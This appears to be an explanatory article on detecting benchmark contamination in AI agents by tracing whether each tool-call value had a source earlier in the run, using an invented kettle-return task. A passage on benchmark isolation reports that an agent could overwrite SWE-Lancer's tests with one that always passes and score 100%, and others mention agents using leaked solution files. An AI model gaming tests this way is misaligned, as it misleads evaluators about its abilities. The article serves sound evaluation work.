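# Detecting benchmark contamination in AI agents by checking their traces for knowledge they should not have

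## Why an agent's final score cannot show whether it already knew the answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI systems. Contamination is access to a benchmark's answers, or to facts that give them away, by a route its designers did not intend. Much of the research on contamination concerns language models that answer one question at a time. The problem is harder with AI agents, because they work through a task in many steps and are usually scored only on the final result. Evaluators can look for contamination by reading the record of an agent's steps and checking whether, at each step, the agent could already have learned the facts it was using.

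### A short run and its trace

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic" for systems that act autonomously, use tools and take several actions in sequence, unlike a model that returns a single response to a prompt. Such an agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. Software around the model picks out text in a set format and runs it as a command. This command, known as a tool call, contains the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs. A tool may run code, open a web page or query a database (request the records that match some condition). The software returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next message or tool call.

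Take an invented shop whose customer-service agent has to handle a return.

1. The customer, Lena Ortiz, gives her name and postcode and asks to return a kettle.
2. The agent calls a look-up tool with the name and postcode and receives her customer ID.
3. The agent queries the database with the customer ID and receives her one order number, W5518204.
4. The agent queries that order and receives its contents: a kettle with the item ID 7740916253, and the card that paid for it.
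5. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item ID and the card.

The trace of this run is a step-by-step record of the messages, any visible reasoning, and every tool call with its arguments and result. It is also called a transcript, trajectory or log. In its engineering guidance, the AI developer Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The order number and item ID in the kettle run are hidden facts, which are values that the task intends the agent to discover at a particular step.

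### What the score leaves out

The kettle run follows the pattern of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark that simulates retail and airline service desks. The agent can read or change the benchmark's database only through tool calls. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the single correct one and checks whether the agent's messages to the customer include all required information, such as a refund amount. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product. The score does not count calls that only read the database.

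Scoring this way avoids penalising a competent agent for holding a different conversation or making its look-ups in a different order. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final database was possible, which let them replace slow human judgement with a quick comparison. They also acknowledged that an agent can pass even if it files a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which violates the shop's policy. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a single check on the end state overlooks how the run went, but uses that check anyway, partly because it is the standard way to report τ-bench results.

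Suppose a second agent goes straight from step 1 to step 5 and fills in the order number, the item ID and the card correctly. The shop records the return, the final database matches the correct one, and the second agent earns the same full mark as the first. Nobody can tell the two runs apart from their scores, because everything used to calculate the scores is identical.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if a passing result means that the agent completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task only by having the ability that the task targets. The second kettle run breaks task validity but not outcome validity, since the return really is in the database. Zhu and colleagues also found an extreme case in which passing did not show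 ability, even without contamination. Some τ-bench airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is an unchanged one. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) took tasks from public datasets and made tools that the tasks needed unavailable. The agents often carried on anyway, and sometimes produced correct outputs. In 91 of 100 cases checked by hand, the agent gave a final answer directly, without calling any required tool. The paper gives memorised benchmark answers as one possible explanation but does not establish this, and a capable model might have worked out some of the answers unaided.

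A few evaluations do check the steps an agent takes. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) lists ToolSandbox, which scores intermediate milestones, and Near-Miss, which checks whether the agent made the look-ups a policy requires before any call that changes data. Both test whether the agent followed a procedure, so a missing look-up counts as a fault whether the agent was careless or already had the value.

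### Two routes to the answer

An agent can get an answer before the run or during it. Training-time contamination happens before the run, when the model learns the answer from its training data. This could easily happen with τ-bench. Yao and colleagues published its code and data, and every task file contains the gold solution, which is the reference sequence of actions with the exact order number, item ID and payment method. A developer who collects public code for training may collect those files too.

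Run-time contamination comes from something the agent reads while it works. In evaluations run by CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, agents found the solution to a hacking challenge that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI calls this "solution contamination" and points out that it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model, so the training data could not have contained the answer. NIST considers a measurement less valid when the agent's solution departs from what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule.

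Mohl and colleagues group leaked answers, solution files and apparent memorisation under one heading, "ground truth access". That category is enough to decide whether a pass is legitimate, but an evaluator must know which kind of access occurred to decide what to repair. The evaluator can delete a stray file and run the task again, but a model that has memorised the answer will still have it on every rerun.

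### Looking for contamination without traces

Established methods look for the benchmark in the training data, or for signs of it in the model's behaviour. The most direct method, text overlap, searches the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. Developers have used runs of eight words, thirteen words or fifty characters. The training data of deployed models is generally unavailable to anyone else, so Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, searched a public stand-in, a large collection of web text called C4, for the items of five question-answering datasets. Depending on the dataset, 3.9% to 11.5% of the questions had a match, as did 2.6% to 5.0% of the questions and answers together. Dammu treats these rates as lower bounds, and a match as a sign of plausible exposure, since outsiders cannot confirm that a given model trained on the page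 or retained it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that overlap searches are also less reliable when the training data contains a paraphrase.

Membership inference works from the model's behaviour instead. It tests whether a particular text was in the training data by measuring, for example, how high a probability the model assigns to its words. The signal from a single text is weak, because a model finds plenty of ordinary sentences easy without having met them. *CleanScore* (2026) relates a survey in which such methods could perform like random guessing on pretraining data. Researchers have tried to strengthen the signal by pooling many texts, and Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, put three of the resulting methods to the test:

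- LLM Dataset Inference computes membership scores for the suspect texts and for comparable texts that the model has certainly never seen. It reports training exposure if the suspect texts look significantly more familiar.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no unseen texts exist. A small model writes artificial endings for real passages, and the test compares the audited model's behaviour on the real and the artificial endings.
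- CoDeC looks for unusual confidence. It places another example from the same dataset in front of a text and measures whether the model predicts the text better or worse. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material. If it lowers the model's confidence on more than 80% of the texts, CoDeC reports contamination; between 60% and 80% it gives no verdict.

The researchers needed models whose training data they could verify. They used Pythia, a fully open model family, on samples of 2,000 documents from its training collection; OLMo 2, whose developers disclose its training mixture; and a group of medical and Polish-language models. Each dataset had a portion meant for training and a portion held back, and the researchers ran LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC on both portions of every dataset. They did not run Post-Hoc Dataset Inference on the medical and Polish models, or on the held-back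 portion of one OLMo 2 dataset because that portion was too small. Across 25 models, the methods gave 201 correct outcomes in 335, or 60%, counting "uncertain" verdicts as not correct. Adding up the paper's results by method gives these totals:

| Method | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Medical and Polish models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
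| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not run | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

These figures overstate how well the methods detect contamination. Half of the 32 Pythia cases were text held back from training, so a rule that always answered "not in the training data" would have scored 16. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference scored lower than that, and CoDeC scored 16 by flagging every case. Similarly, the method that scored 13 of 15 on OLMo 2 almost always answered "no", which was the right answer in 12 of those cases.

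LLM Dataset Inference is the strongest of the three. It correctly flagged the school-mathematics problems that OLMo 2 had trained on. It also wrongly flagged the training portions of MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 had not trained on, at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two portions of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or style, and that this difference causes the false flags. On the medical models, the method missed the training portion of one exam dataset every time. The study ran each method with default settings on models of up to 27 billion parameters. It did not cover free-form generation, so it contains no direct evidence on agent benchmarks.

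Contamination is probably even harder to detect in agent benchmarks, because they are small. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) calculate how much contamination must be present for a statistical test to detect it. For a benchmark of m items, the smallest contaminated share that a test will catch four times out of five, at a 5% false-alarm rate, is roughly 2.486 / (e√m), where e is the gap between the average test scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen ones. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With a gap of half a standard deviation, about 46% of the retail tasks or 70% of the airline tasks would have to be contaminated for the test to be that reliable. The formula is a first approximation, and Shihab and colleagues found it inaccurate at small sample sizes in their own experiments. Their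 broader point still holds that a result of "no evidence" may mean either that the benchmark is clean or that the test is weak.

These methods do not settle whether an agent already knew the answers behind its score. Several of them need word probabilities that the user of a closed model often cannot obtain. Their results apply to a dataset, but an evaluator wants to know about a particular pass. A test for training exposure also cannot detect an answer that the agent read in a stray file during the run.

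### What a trace can add

A trace provides a different kind of evidence, the order of events. If an agent uses a fact before anything in the run could have given it that fact, the fact did not come from the work the task required. In the shortened kettle run, the agent uses the item ID in the return call, although it never looked the ID up in the database and no earlier message or result contains it. An evaluator can establish this from the trace alone, without the training data or word probabilities.

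A trace can show that a fact did not come from a tool without showing where it did come from. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes agents that solve arithmetic problems with a calculator tool. When the researchers corrupted the calculator's result, a model would sometimes continue with a different value, often the correct one, without calling the tool again or mentioning an error. The model could have calculated that value itself, so the researchers then used a chemistry task whose answers depend on retrieved energy values that the model cannot recompute. Similarly, a model cannot work out the item ID 7740916253 by reasoning about kettles. Even so, a memorised task file, a leak in the prompt and a very lucky guess would all leave the trace without a source for the ID. The missing source is also evidence about one run only, since a model may have seen the kettle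 task in training and none of the other 114.

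## Listing what the agent may know at each step

Before calling the item ID in the shortened kettle run premature, an evaluator needs to list everything the agent could have learned by that step. The evaluator may flag an uncontaminated agent if the list omits a source, or miss a contaminated one if the list includes too much.

### Allowed knowledge and unexplained values

Number the steps of a run 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let P be everything in the agent's prompt before the run starts, and let Rᵢ be whatever reaches the agent at step i, such as a customer's message or a tool's result. Let G be the general knowledge that the benchmark permits. Finally, let D(X) be the facts in X together with everything that follows from them by permitted operations, such as addition. The allowed knowledge at step t is

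Kₜ = D(P ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₜ₋₁ ∪ G)

At step t, the agent may use its prompt, the results of all earlier steps, permitted general knowledge, and anything it can derive from these. This excludes the result of step t, which the agent receives only after acting.

Let Vₜ be the values in the agent's action at step t, leaving out those that it is free to make up, such as the wording of a note. A value v is unexplained at step t if

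v ∈ Vₜ and v ∉ Kₜ

that is, if the agent uses v at step t although its allowed knowledge at that step does not contain v.

Kₜ only grows as the run goes on, so every fact has an earliest step at which the agent may use it. When an agent sends several tool calls in one message, those calls share a step because the agent wrote them all before seeing any results.

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in training a critic model to catch bad tool calls before they run. The critic is given the earlier observations and actions, the current observation, the tools and the domain's rules, but nothing from later in the run. The teacher model that labels its training examples is also given privileged information, such as the correct sequence of actions, because the context at a step is often not enough to tell whether an action is right. An evaluator can similarly use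 the gold solution to find out which values to look for, but not as a source for Kₜ.

### Which sources count

The system prompt, policy text and tool descriptions belong in P. In τ-bench, the policy describes the databases, the procedures and the restrictions the agent must follow. The tools enforce some of these restrictions. For example, Yao and colleagues describe how a call with a payment ID not in the customer's profile returns the error "payment not found". Error messages therefore belong in Rᵢ. If an agent tries one card and gets this error, it has legitimately learned that the card is wrong and, if there are only two cards, which one is right.

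The customer's messages also belong on the list. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that describes who the customer is and what they want. The simulated customer has no access to the database or the agent's tool calls, but its instruction may contain details that the agent has not looked up. If an evaluator leaves the customer's messages off the list, details the agent learned from them will look like leaks.

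The agent's own statements are not sources. Suppose the agent writes at step 2 that Lena's order is W5518204 and uses the number at step 3. The number appears earlier in the trace only because the agent wrote it there. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for grading traces, has a rubric for this problem. Graders look for each claim's source in observations, tool outputs or prior context, and flag phrases such as "as we determined earlier" when no such step took place.

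It helps to record the source of each entry in the list. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating multi-turn tool-use data, labels the source of every tool-call argument as the initial state, an earlier tool result, an earlier user message or the agent's own invention. The label for a tool result includes the turn and the field. A further label marks a recovery value for when the intended source is unavailable.

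Source labels matter because Kₜ can include values the agent should not have been given. Mohl and colleagues mention that an earlier review found a data leak in a "few-shot" τ-bench agent, meaning one with worked examples in its prompt. If worked examples contain the answer to a task, the formula counts that answer as allowed, and the evaluator can detect the leak only from the source label.

For open-ended tasks, the list becomes an inventory of files and web requests. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a judge looks for contamination in runs where the agent had internet access through a proxy, a server that logs its requests and blocks known sources of contamination. The judge receives the agent's prompt, workspace, unlabelled dataset, full trace and web logs. It also receives the file of correct answers and is told that the agent did not have this file. If the trace mentions a download that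 is missing from the workspace, the judge has to reconstruct it, because a file's name does not show what the agent learned from it.

### How much general knowledge to permit

Saeidi and colleagues give their critic a context with no separate term for general knowledge. A contamination check needs one, because an airline agent should not have to look up that JFK is in New York. A workable rule is to permit whatever a competent newcomer could know without having seen the benchmark's files.

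The rule is easy to apply to an invented shop. Yao and colleagues filled τ-bench's databases by running code written with GPT-4's help, so a model that had not seen the benchmark could not know the order numbers. The rule is harder to apply to a benchmark about public facts. If a task asks the agent to search for the year a museum opened, the model may remember the year from an encyclopaedia. The evaluator can permit such facts and accept that memorised answers will go unnoticed, or forbid them and accept that some flags will come from general knowledge. If such facts are forbidden, a flag shows that the agent did not need the search, but the model may never have seen the task.

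### What counts as derivation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agent runs, define derivation as producing new content by transforming a source. The transformation need not be correct. For a contamination check, three kinds cover most cases:

- Reformatting changes how a value looks, as when "#W5518204" becomes "W5518204" or "3 May" becomes "05-03".
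- Arithmetic produces totals, differences and counts.
- Joining combines two results, for example by taking a product from an order and finding its cheapest version in the catalogue.

One τ-bench task appears to need both joining and arithmetic. A customer wants to return a water bottle, exchange two other items for their cheapest versions, and know how much each option would save. The agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The first is the bottle's price in the database. The second is presumably the saving from the exchanges, which the agent must calculate by joining the order to the catalogue and subtracting prices. A check that accepted only numbers copied exactly from the agent's sources would flag 41.64 even in a run without contamination.

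But D should not include every possible calculation, because enough additions and subtractions could produce almost any price from the other numbers in a long trace. *TRACER* (2026) requires agents to support each sentence in an answer with an exact excerpt from a tool output and a label for how the sentence relates to it, such as quotation, compression or inference. For an inference, the excerpt must contain the key facts behind the deduction. An evaluator who accepts a derived value can similarly record the inputs and the operation. If the operation has no purpose in the task, the match is probably a coincidence.

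Even a sensible derivation shows only that the agent could have worked out the value. An agent that remembers the saving of 41.64 will pass the check if it has also seen the right prices. Wang and colleagues treat whether a source actually influenced a step as a separate question, which usually takes a rerun or some other intervention to answer.

### Choosing the hidden facts

An evaluator can start with the values in the gold solution, then add those an agent needs to reach it, such as a customer ID. The evaluator does not need to follow every value in the trace.

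The most useful hidden facts are hard to guess and have only one source in the run. The agent also needs them to pass the task, since a value it never has to supply may never appear in the trace. The agent should not be able to work them out from a naming convention. τ-bench builds its customer IDs from the customer's name and four digits, as in "mei_davis_8935", so an agent that knows the name and the convention only has to guess the digits. The table applies these conditions to the kettle task, with a customer ID in the same style.

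| Value | Chance of a blind guess | Other ways to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, W5518204 | 1 in 10 million | None, unless the customer mentions it |
| Item ID, 7740916253 | 1 in 10 billion | A catalogue tool, if the shop has one |
| Customer ID, lena_ortiz_4827 | 1 in 10,000, given the name and the convention | None |
| An order status, such as "shipped" | 1 in 5, if there are five statuses | The policy may list the statuses, and the customer's request may imply the right one |

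Suppose an agent with the task in memory always gives the right value, and an agent without it guesses correctly with probability g. A correct unexplained value is then 1/g times as likely if the agent has the task in memory as if it doesn't. This ratio is 5 for the status and ten million for the seven-digit order number. In practice, the status is even weaker evidence because the agent can use context to guess it. For example, a customer who asks where her parcel is has probably ordered something that has already shipped.

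Benchmark designers have their own reasons to avoid guessable answers. Mohl and colleagues list small answer spaces, and prompts that narrow the plausible answers, among the flaws that let an agent pass without doing the task. Some tasks have no usable hidden fact, such as τ-bench's impossible tasks, which Zhu and colleagues put at 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that remembers such a task can refuse at once, and a bare refusal contains no value to check.

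### The kettle task step by step

Suppose that in the kettle task, the shop accepts returns only for delivered orders, refunds the card used to pay, and keeps £4.00 for postage. These rules are in the policy, so they belong in P. Suppose also that the run has a sixth step, in which the agent tells Lena how much she will receive. Each row of the table adds to the knowledge in the rows above it.

| Step | What happens | Known before the step | Learned at the step | Premature at the step |
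|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lena writes to the shop | Policy, tool descriptions | Her name and postcode, her wish to return a kettle | (the agent has not acted yet) |
| 2 | The agent looks her up by name and postcode | Also her name and postcode | Customer ID lena_ortiz_4827 | Customer ID, order number, item ID, card ID, price |
| 3 | The agent queries the database with the customer ID | Also the customer ID | Order number W5518204 | Order number, item ID, card ID, price |
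| 4 | The agent queries the order | Also the order number | Item ID 7740916253, card ID card_3390172, price £38.50, status "delivered" | Item ID, card ID, price |
| 5 | The agent calls the return tool with the order number, item ID and card ID | Also the contents of the order | Confirmation, with return reference 61840 | Return reference |
| 6 | The agent tells Lena that she will receive £34.50 | Also the return reference | Nothing | Nothing |

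No tool returns £34.50, but the agent can calculate it by subtracting the postage from the price once it has read the order. The last column omits the order status because it is too easy to guess.

In the shortened run, by contrast, the agent calls the return tool straight after Lena's message, which makes the call its step 2. V₂ contains the order number, the item ID and the card ID. K₂ contains only the policy, the tool descriptions, general knowledge, what Lena wrote and whatever follows from these, so all three values in V₂ are unexplained.

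The table describes one route through the task, and agents may take others. If Lena gives her order number in her first message, the agent may use it from step 2 onwards. If she has two orders, step 3 returns both numbers, and an agent that opens the right one first may have been lucky, but it has used only a number it was given. An evaluator should therefore decide before any runs which calls can reveal each hidden fact, but work out Kₜ separately for each trace.

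### Keeping the answers away from the agent

The formula allows anything that reaches the agent during the run, so it works only if the environment keeps the answers out of reach. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues requires that the agent be "completely isolated from any ground truth information", meaning the correct results used for scoring (item T.5 in their paper, and II.5 in the online version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*). The item before it requires evaluators to clear all leftover data between runs.

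Both requirements have gone unmet in practice. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. An agent without the password could still list the archive's contents, replace the tests with one that always passes, and score 100% without solving anything.

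In the same assessment, τ-bench met the isolation requirement because its agents cannot access the file system. This requirement concerns the environment, and a separate item covers measures against data contamination, such as a private test set. τ-bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld all met the isolation requirement but failed the contamination one. Such benchmarks suit a trace check well because, if the isolation holds, the answers should not be in any Rᵢ but may well be in the model's memory. An unexplained value is then a reason to suspect that it came from memory.

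### Tools that do not work as described

Evaluators often rely on a tool's description to work out what the agent learns from it. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested whether such descriptions are accurate. For each tool they wrote an "executable contract", a set of testable clauses about what the tool requires and what it changes, and cited the text behind each clause where there was any. A program then started a fresh copy of the environment, called the tool and compared the data before and after. The main audit covered 34 tools from four benchmarks, and the researchers read the code of one benchmark by hand instead of running the program on it. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grading method, and found more defects in follow-up audits. Three of the defects they found would make a list of allowed knowledge wrong:

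- In MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system, every attempt to change a record returns a message that the request "executed successfully", but no record changes. An agent may reasonably mention the change later. If the evaluator builds Kₜ from the stored records, that statement looks unexplained.
- In tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a tool adds data to a customer's phone line. According to its description the line must be active, but the code for this check is switched off. An evaluator who trusts the description would conclude from a successful call that the agent now knows the line is active, when the call shows nothing of the kind.
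- In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents' resistance to malicious instructions, a cancelled calendar event should disappear from the calendar. The tool only changes the event's status, and the agent can still find the event and read its details. This defect came to light in a follow-up audit of twelve more AgentDojo tools.

The safest remedy is to fill each Rᵢ with the text that the tool actually returned in the trace. Tool descriptions still belong in P, because the agent reads and acts on them. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly accept a simplified tool as long as the simplification is disclosed where the agent can see it. A developer's comment in the source code does not count as disclosure, and does not belong in P, unless the agent can open that code.

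The evaluator cannot use returned text to correct a forecast of which call reveals which fact. Someone has to try the tools, and replaying the gold solutions may not be enough, since none of tau2-bench's gold solutions triggers either of the benchmark's two defects. Automated testing can miss defects too. When the researchers planted 51 defects in real tools, their program detected 11 and missed 33 outright. In 29 of those 33, a clause covered the defect but no test call exposed it.

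It is hard to tell how common such mismatches are. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined all 25 of AgentDojo's data-changing tools and found that at least 5 did not match their descriptions, but they chose some of the other benchmarks because they already knew of defects there. They also left out tools that only read data, which supply most of the entries in a list like the one for the kettle task. If the description of the shop's look-up tool mentions only a customer ID, but the tool returns Lena's whole record, including her order number, then the agent may use the order number from step 3. An evaluator working from the description would wrongly flag the agent for skipping a query it did not need.

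## Checking tool calls and database queries against earlier results

Once an evaluator has decided what the agent may know at each step, a program can do most of the checking. It reads the trace in order, extracts the values from each tool call, and searches for each value in everything the agent had received by then. Security researchers already trace tool-call values in similar ways to stop agents from acting on malicious text. But no published study appears to report how often exact matching wrongly flags clean agents or misses contaminated ones. The procedure below combines parts that researchers built for other purposes, so an evaluator should test it on runs known to be clean before relying on it.

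### The matching algorithm

A literal is a value written out in a call, such as an order number, a date or an amount. The program keeps a store of everything the agent has received so far and compares each literal with it:

```
known   = system prompt, policy text, tool descriptions
flagged = empty list

for each step, in order:
    for each tool call the agent sends at this step:
        for each literal in the call:
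            skip it if the agent is free to make it up
            skip it if it appears in known
            skip it if a permitted transformation of known gives it
            if it is not yet in flagged:
                add it, with the step, the call and the result
    add everything that reaches the agent at this step to known

report flagged
```

The program has to check all of a step's calls before it adds that step's results to the earlier results, because a query's result often contains the value the agent searched for. If an agent queries an order number it has never seen and the result repeats it, the number will seem at every later step to have come from an earlier result. An error message such as "order W5518204 not found" has the same effect. For this reason, the program records the step at which a value first appears.

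Most tool calls have named arguments, which are easy to separate. A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, needs a parser, which is a program that splits the query into its parts:

```
SELECT item_id, price FROM order_items
WHERE order_number = 'W5518204' AND order_date >= '2026-05-01'
```

SELECT names the columns the agent wants, FROM names the table, and WHERE sets the conditions a row must meet. The parser returns one table name, four column names, an order number and a date. It should also keep each value with its column and comparison. A condition such as `order_number LIKE 'W5518%'` matches every order number that starts with W5518, and an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing those four digits.

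Shell commands need similar treatment. *StateMirror* (2026), which checks coding agents' commands before they run, extracts program names, test names and file paths from them. The parser must also account for how each tool interprets its arguments. In one of the paper's examples, an agent entered `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool expected a file name after the search term and treated 100 as the file name.

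*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives usable rules for this search. The paper studies language models that judge tool calls, and it uses the rules to determine which argument values had a source in the earlier text. A value counts as found if its exact text occurs there, with the same capital letters. Numbers have to stand alone, so 25 does not match part of 1925, 25.4 or A25. Strings of up to three characters also have to be separate from neighbouring letters and digits. For a list, all the elements must be present. If the exact search fails, the rules allow one change of format, either ignoring capitals and extra spaces or matching values that represent the same date, number or true/false value.

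A contamination check needs a few more transformations, including ones for letter prefixes and units. Under the rule for numbers, 5518204 does not match W5518204, because the digits touch a letter. The database in *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026), an agent benchmark, stores money in whole cents, so a stored amount of 3850 should match 38.50.

Many legitimate values have no match, even under sensible rules. Ma and colleagues applied their rules to the correct argument values in two benchmarks of multi-step tool use. In ComplexFuncBench, 462 of 1,639 values (28%) matched nothing in the full history, as did 2,150 of 7,428 (29%) in FinTrace, a set of financial queries. Contamination cannot explain these values, because they came from the benchmarks' own reference calls. A program that checked every argument would flag more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. An agent has to infer some values, such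 as a date range that fits a loosely worded request. The share should be much lower for a short list of hidden facts, since an agent copies an order number instead of inferring it, but Ma and colleagues did not measure this.

### Two runs of the kettle task

Suppose the shop's agent has a customer look-up tool, a database that it can query in SQL, and a return tool. The tool descriptions list the tables and columns, so these names are in the store from the start. In a clean run, the program finds a source for every value:

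| Step | Call | Hidden facts and details used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `find_customer("Lena Ortiz", "BS3 9XW")` | Name, postcode | Lena's message at step 1 |
| 3 | `SELECT order_number FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 'lena_ortiz_4827'` | Customer ID | Result of step 2 |
| 4 | `SELECT item_id, card_id, price, status FROM order_items WHERE order_number = 'W5518204'` | Order number | Result of step 3 |
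| 5 | `return_item("W5518204", "7740916253", "card_3390172")` | Order number, item ID, card ID | Results of steps 3 and 4 |

In a second run, the agent looks Lena up but never asks the database which orders are hers:

| Step | Call | Hidden facts and details used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `find_customer("Lena Ortiz", "BS3 9XW")` | Name, postcode | Lena's message at step 1 |
| 3 | `SELECT order_number, item_id, card_id, price, status FROM order_items WHERE order_number = 'W5518204'` | Order number | None |
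| 4 | `return_item("W5518204", "7740916253", "card_3390172")` | Order number, item ID, card ID | Result of step 3, which repeats the order number |

The program reports one value: W5518204, first used at step 3, in a query that succeeded.

By step 4 of the second run, every value in the return call has a source, but the agent obtained the item ID and card ID only by using an order number it should not have had. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes AuthorityFlow, a security system that traces such dependencies. For each argument, it identifies the facts needed to derive the value, including intermediate ones, and links each fact to a specific passage in the task or in a tool's output. An evaluator can similarly mark the item ID and card ID as dependent on the flagged order number. This distinguishes a run that rests entirely on an unexplained value from one in which the agent properly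 looked up the number soon afterwards.

AuthorityFlow keeps the intermediate facts so that an agent cannot justify a value just because the same text appears elsewhere in its context. A contamination check faces the same risk, because short values can match unrelated text by chance. For example, an agent might use the £38.50 price of Lena's kettle before looking it up, when an earlier catalogue search had returned a toaster at the same price. The checks in *From Evidence to Action* require evidence to concern the same entity and state as the action it supports. By that standard, only a record of Lena's kettle can explain how the agent knew its price.

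The customer's messages can explain more in some tasks than in others. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) used 87 retail tasks from τ-bench. In 59 of them, the simulated customer's instruction contained only a name and US postcode. In the other 28, it also contained a user ID, an order number or a street address.

### The chance of an accidental match

An agent that picks a seven-digit order number at random has a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of naming Lena's order. If the database contains 1,000 live orders, its chance of naming one of them is 1 in 10,000.

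Over a whole evaluation, the expected number of accidental hits is

E = T × q × L / S

where T is the number of traces, q the number of guesses in each, L the number of values that would count as a hit, and S the number of possible values. With 500 traces and 20 guesses in each, the agents make 10,000 guesses. If any of the 1,000 live orders counts as a hit, E is 1, and the chance of at least one accidental hit is about 63%. If only the order belonging to the task counts, E is 0.001. An evaluator should therefore count hits on the task's own order separately from hits on other customers' orders.

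The number of guesses also matters within a single trace. Suppose the evaluator believes beforehand that 1 run in 1,000 involves a memorised order number, and that such a run always hits a live order. If an agent makes one guess and it hits, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the agent knew the number. With 20 guesses, an agent would have about a 1 in 500 chance of at least one hit by luck, so the odds that an agent with a hit knew the number fall to about 1 to 2. These odds compare memory only with luck, and a leak during the run would produce the same hit.

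The calculation also assumes that every seven-digit number is equally likely, but many shops issue order numbers in sequence. If the 1,000 live orders run from W5518000 to W5518999, and a tool description uses W5518001 as an example, an agent that tries a nearby number will almost always hit a live order. S should be the number of values that an agent new to the benchmark might try, which can be far smaller than the number the format allows. One way to estimate S is to give the same prompt to a model trained before the benchmark existed and count how often its guesses match a live order.

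### Failed calls and first-try hits

Agents often invent values when they lack the right ones, so an unexplained value is often just a mistake. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists inventing missing arguments as one way agents fail when their tools are unreliable. Ma and colleagues collected 999 wrong argument values from real models' calls in ComplexFuncBench, and 747 of them matched nothing in the history.

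The result of the call helps distinguish a made-up number from one the agent already knew. In a database with 1,000 live orders, only one in 10,000 seven-digit numbers belongs to an order, so a call with an invented number almost always fails. A failed call with an unexplained number therefore suggests that the agent knew the format and made up the digits. If the agent names the right order at its first attempt, it is very unlikely to have invented the number.

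This distinction changes how an evaluator can use existing measures of hallucination. BekchiAI includes tasks in which an agent must find a web page without being given its address. Toruk counts an address as fabricated if it is neither a real page in the benchmark's index nor among the results of any search, so it reasonably excludes real addresses that no search returned. A contamination check should look for those addresses, although they are weak evidence when they belong to a well-known site, because the agent may know them from general knowledge.

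A failed call does not prove that the identifier was wrong. Tian and colleagues test agents with tools that time out or crash after receiving a valid call, and with faults in the software between the model and the tool that can drop, rename or shorten an argument. An evaluator should look up the identifier directly in the database and log the call both as the model wrote it and as the tool received it. Otherwise a shortened W5518204 could look invented.

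Some failed calls are evidence of memory. If the benchmark's maintainers have changed its data, an agent may use an order number that was correct in an earlier public version, which a search of the old files would find. Errors in the gold solution can also reveal memory. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that the stored reference contradicted the task's own query in 38% of the tasks it could verify. If the reference for the kettle task mistakenly contained a toaster's item ID, an agent working from Lena's request would have no reason to return the toaster, so doing so would suggest that it had memorized the reference.

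### Provenance tracking in security tools

Provenance tracking records where a piece of data came from and how it changed. Taint tracking, a related security technique, marks data from untrusted sources and follows the marks through a program. Both are useful against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to individual tool-call arguments. An agent that emails a summary of a web page should take the body of the email from the page, but not the recipient. The paper's monitor, PACT, tracks the source of each argument separately. It first looks for exact matches, then applies rules for common transformations, and finally uses a language model to classify what remains unclear. On 20 real tools, this process identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time.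 When given the correct sources, PACT made no errors on the paper's diagnostic tests. Fan and colleagues conclude that identifying sources is one of the main remaining obstacles to using such a monitor automatically.

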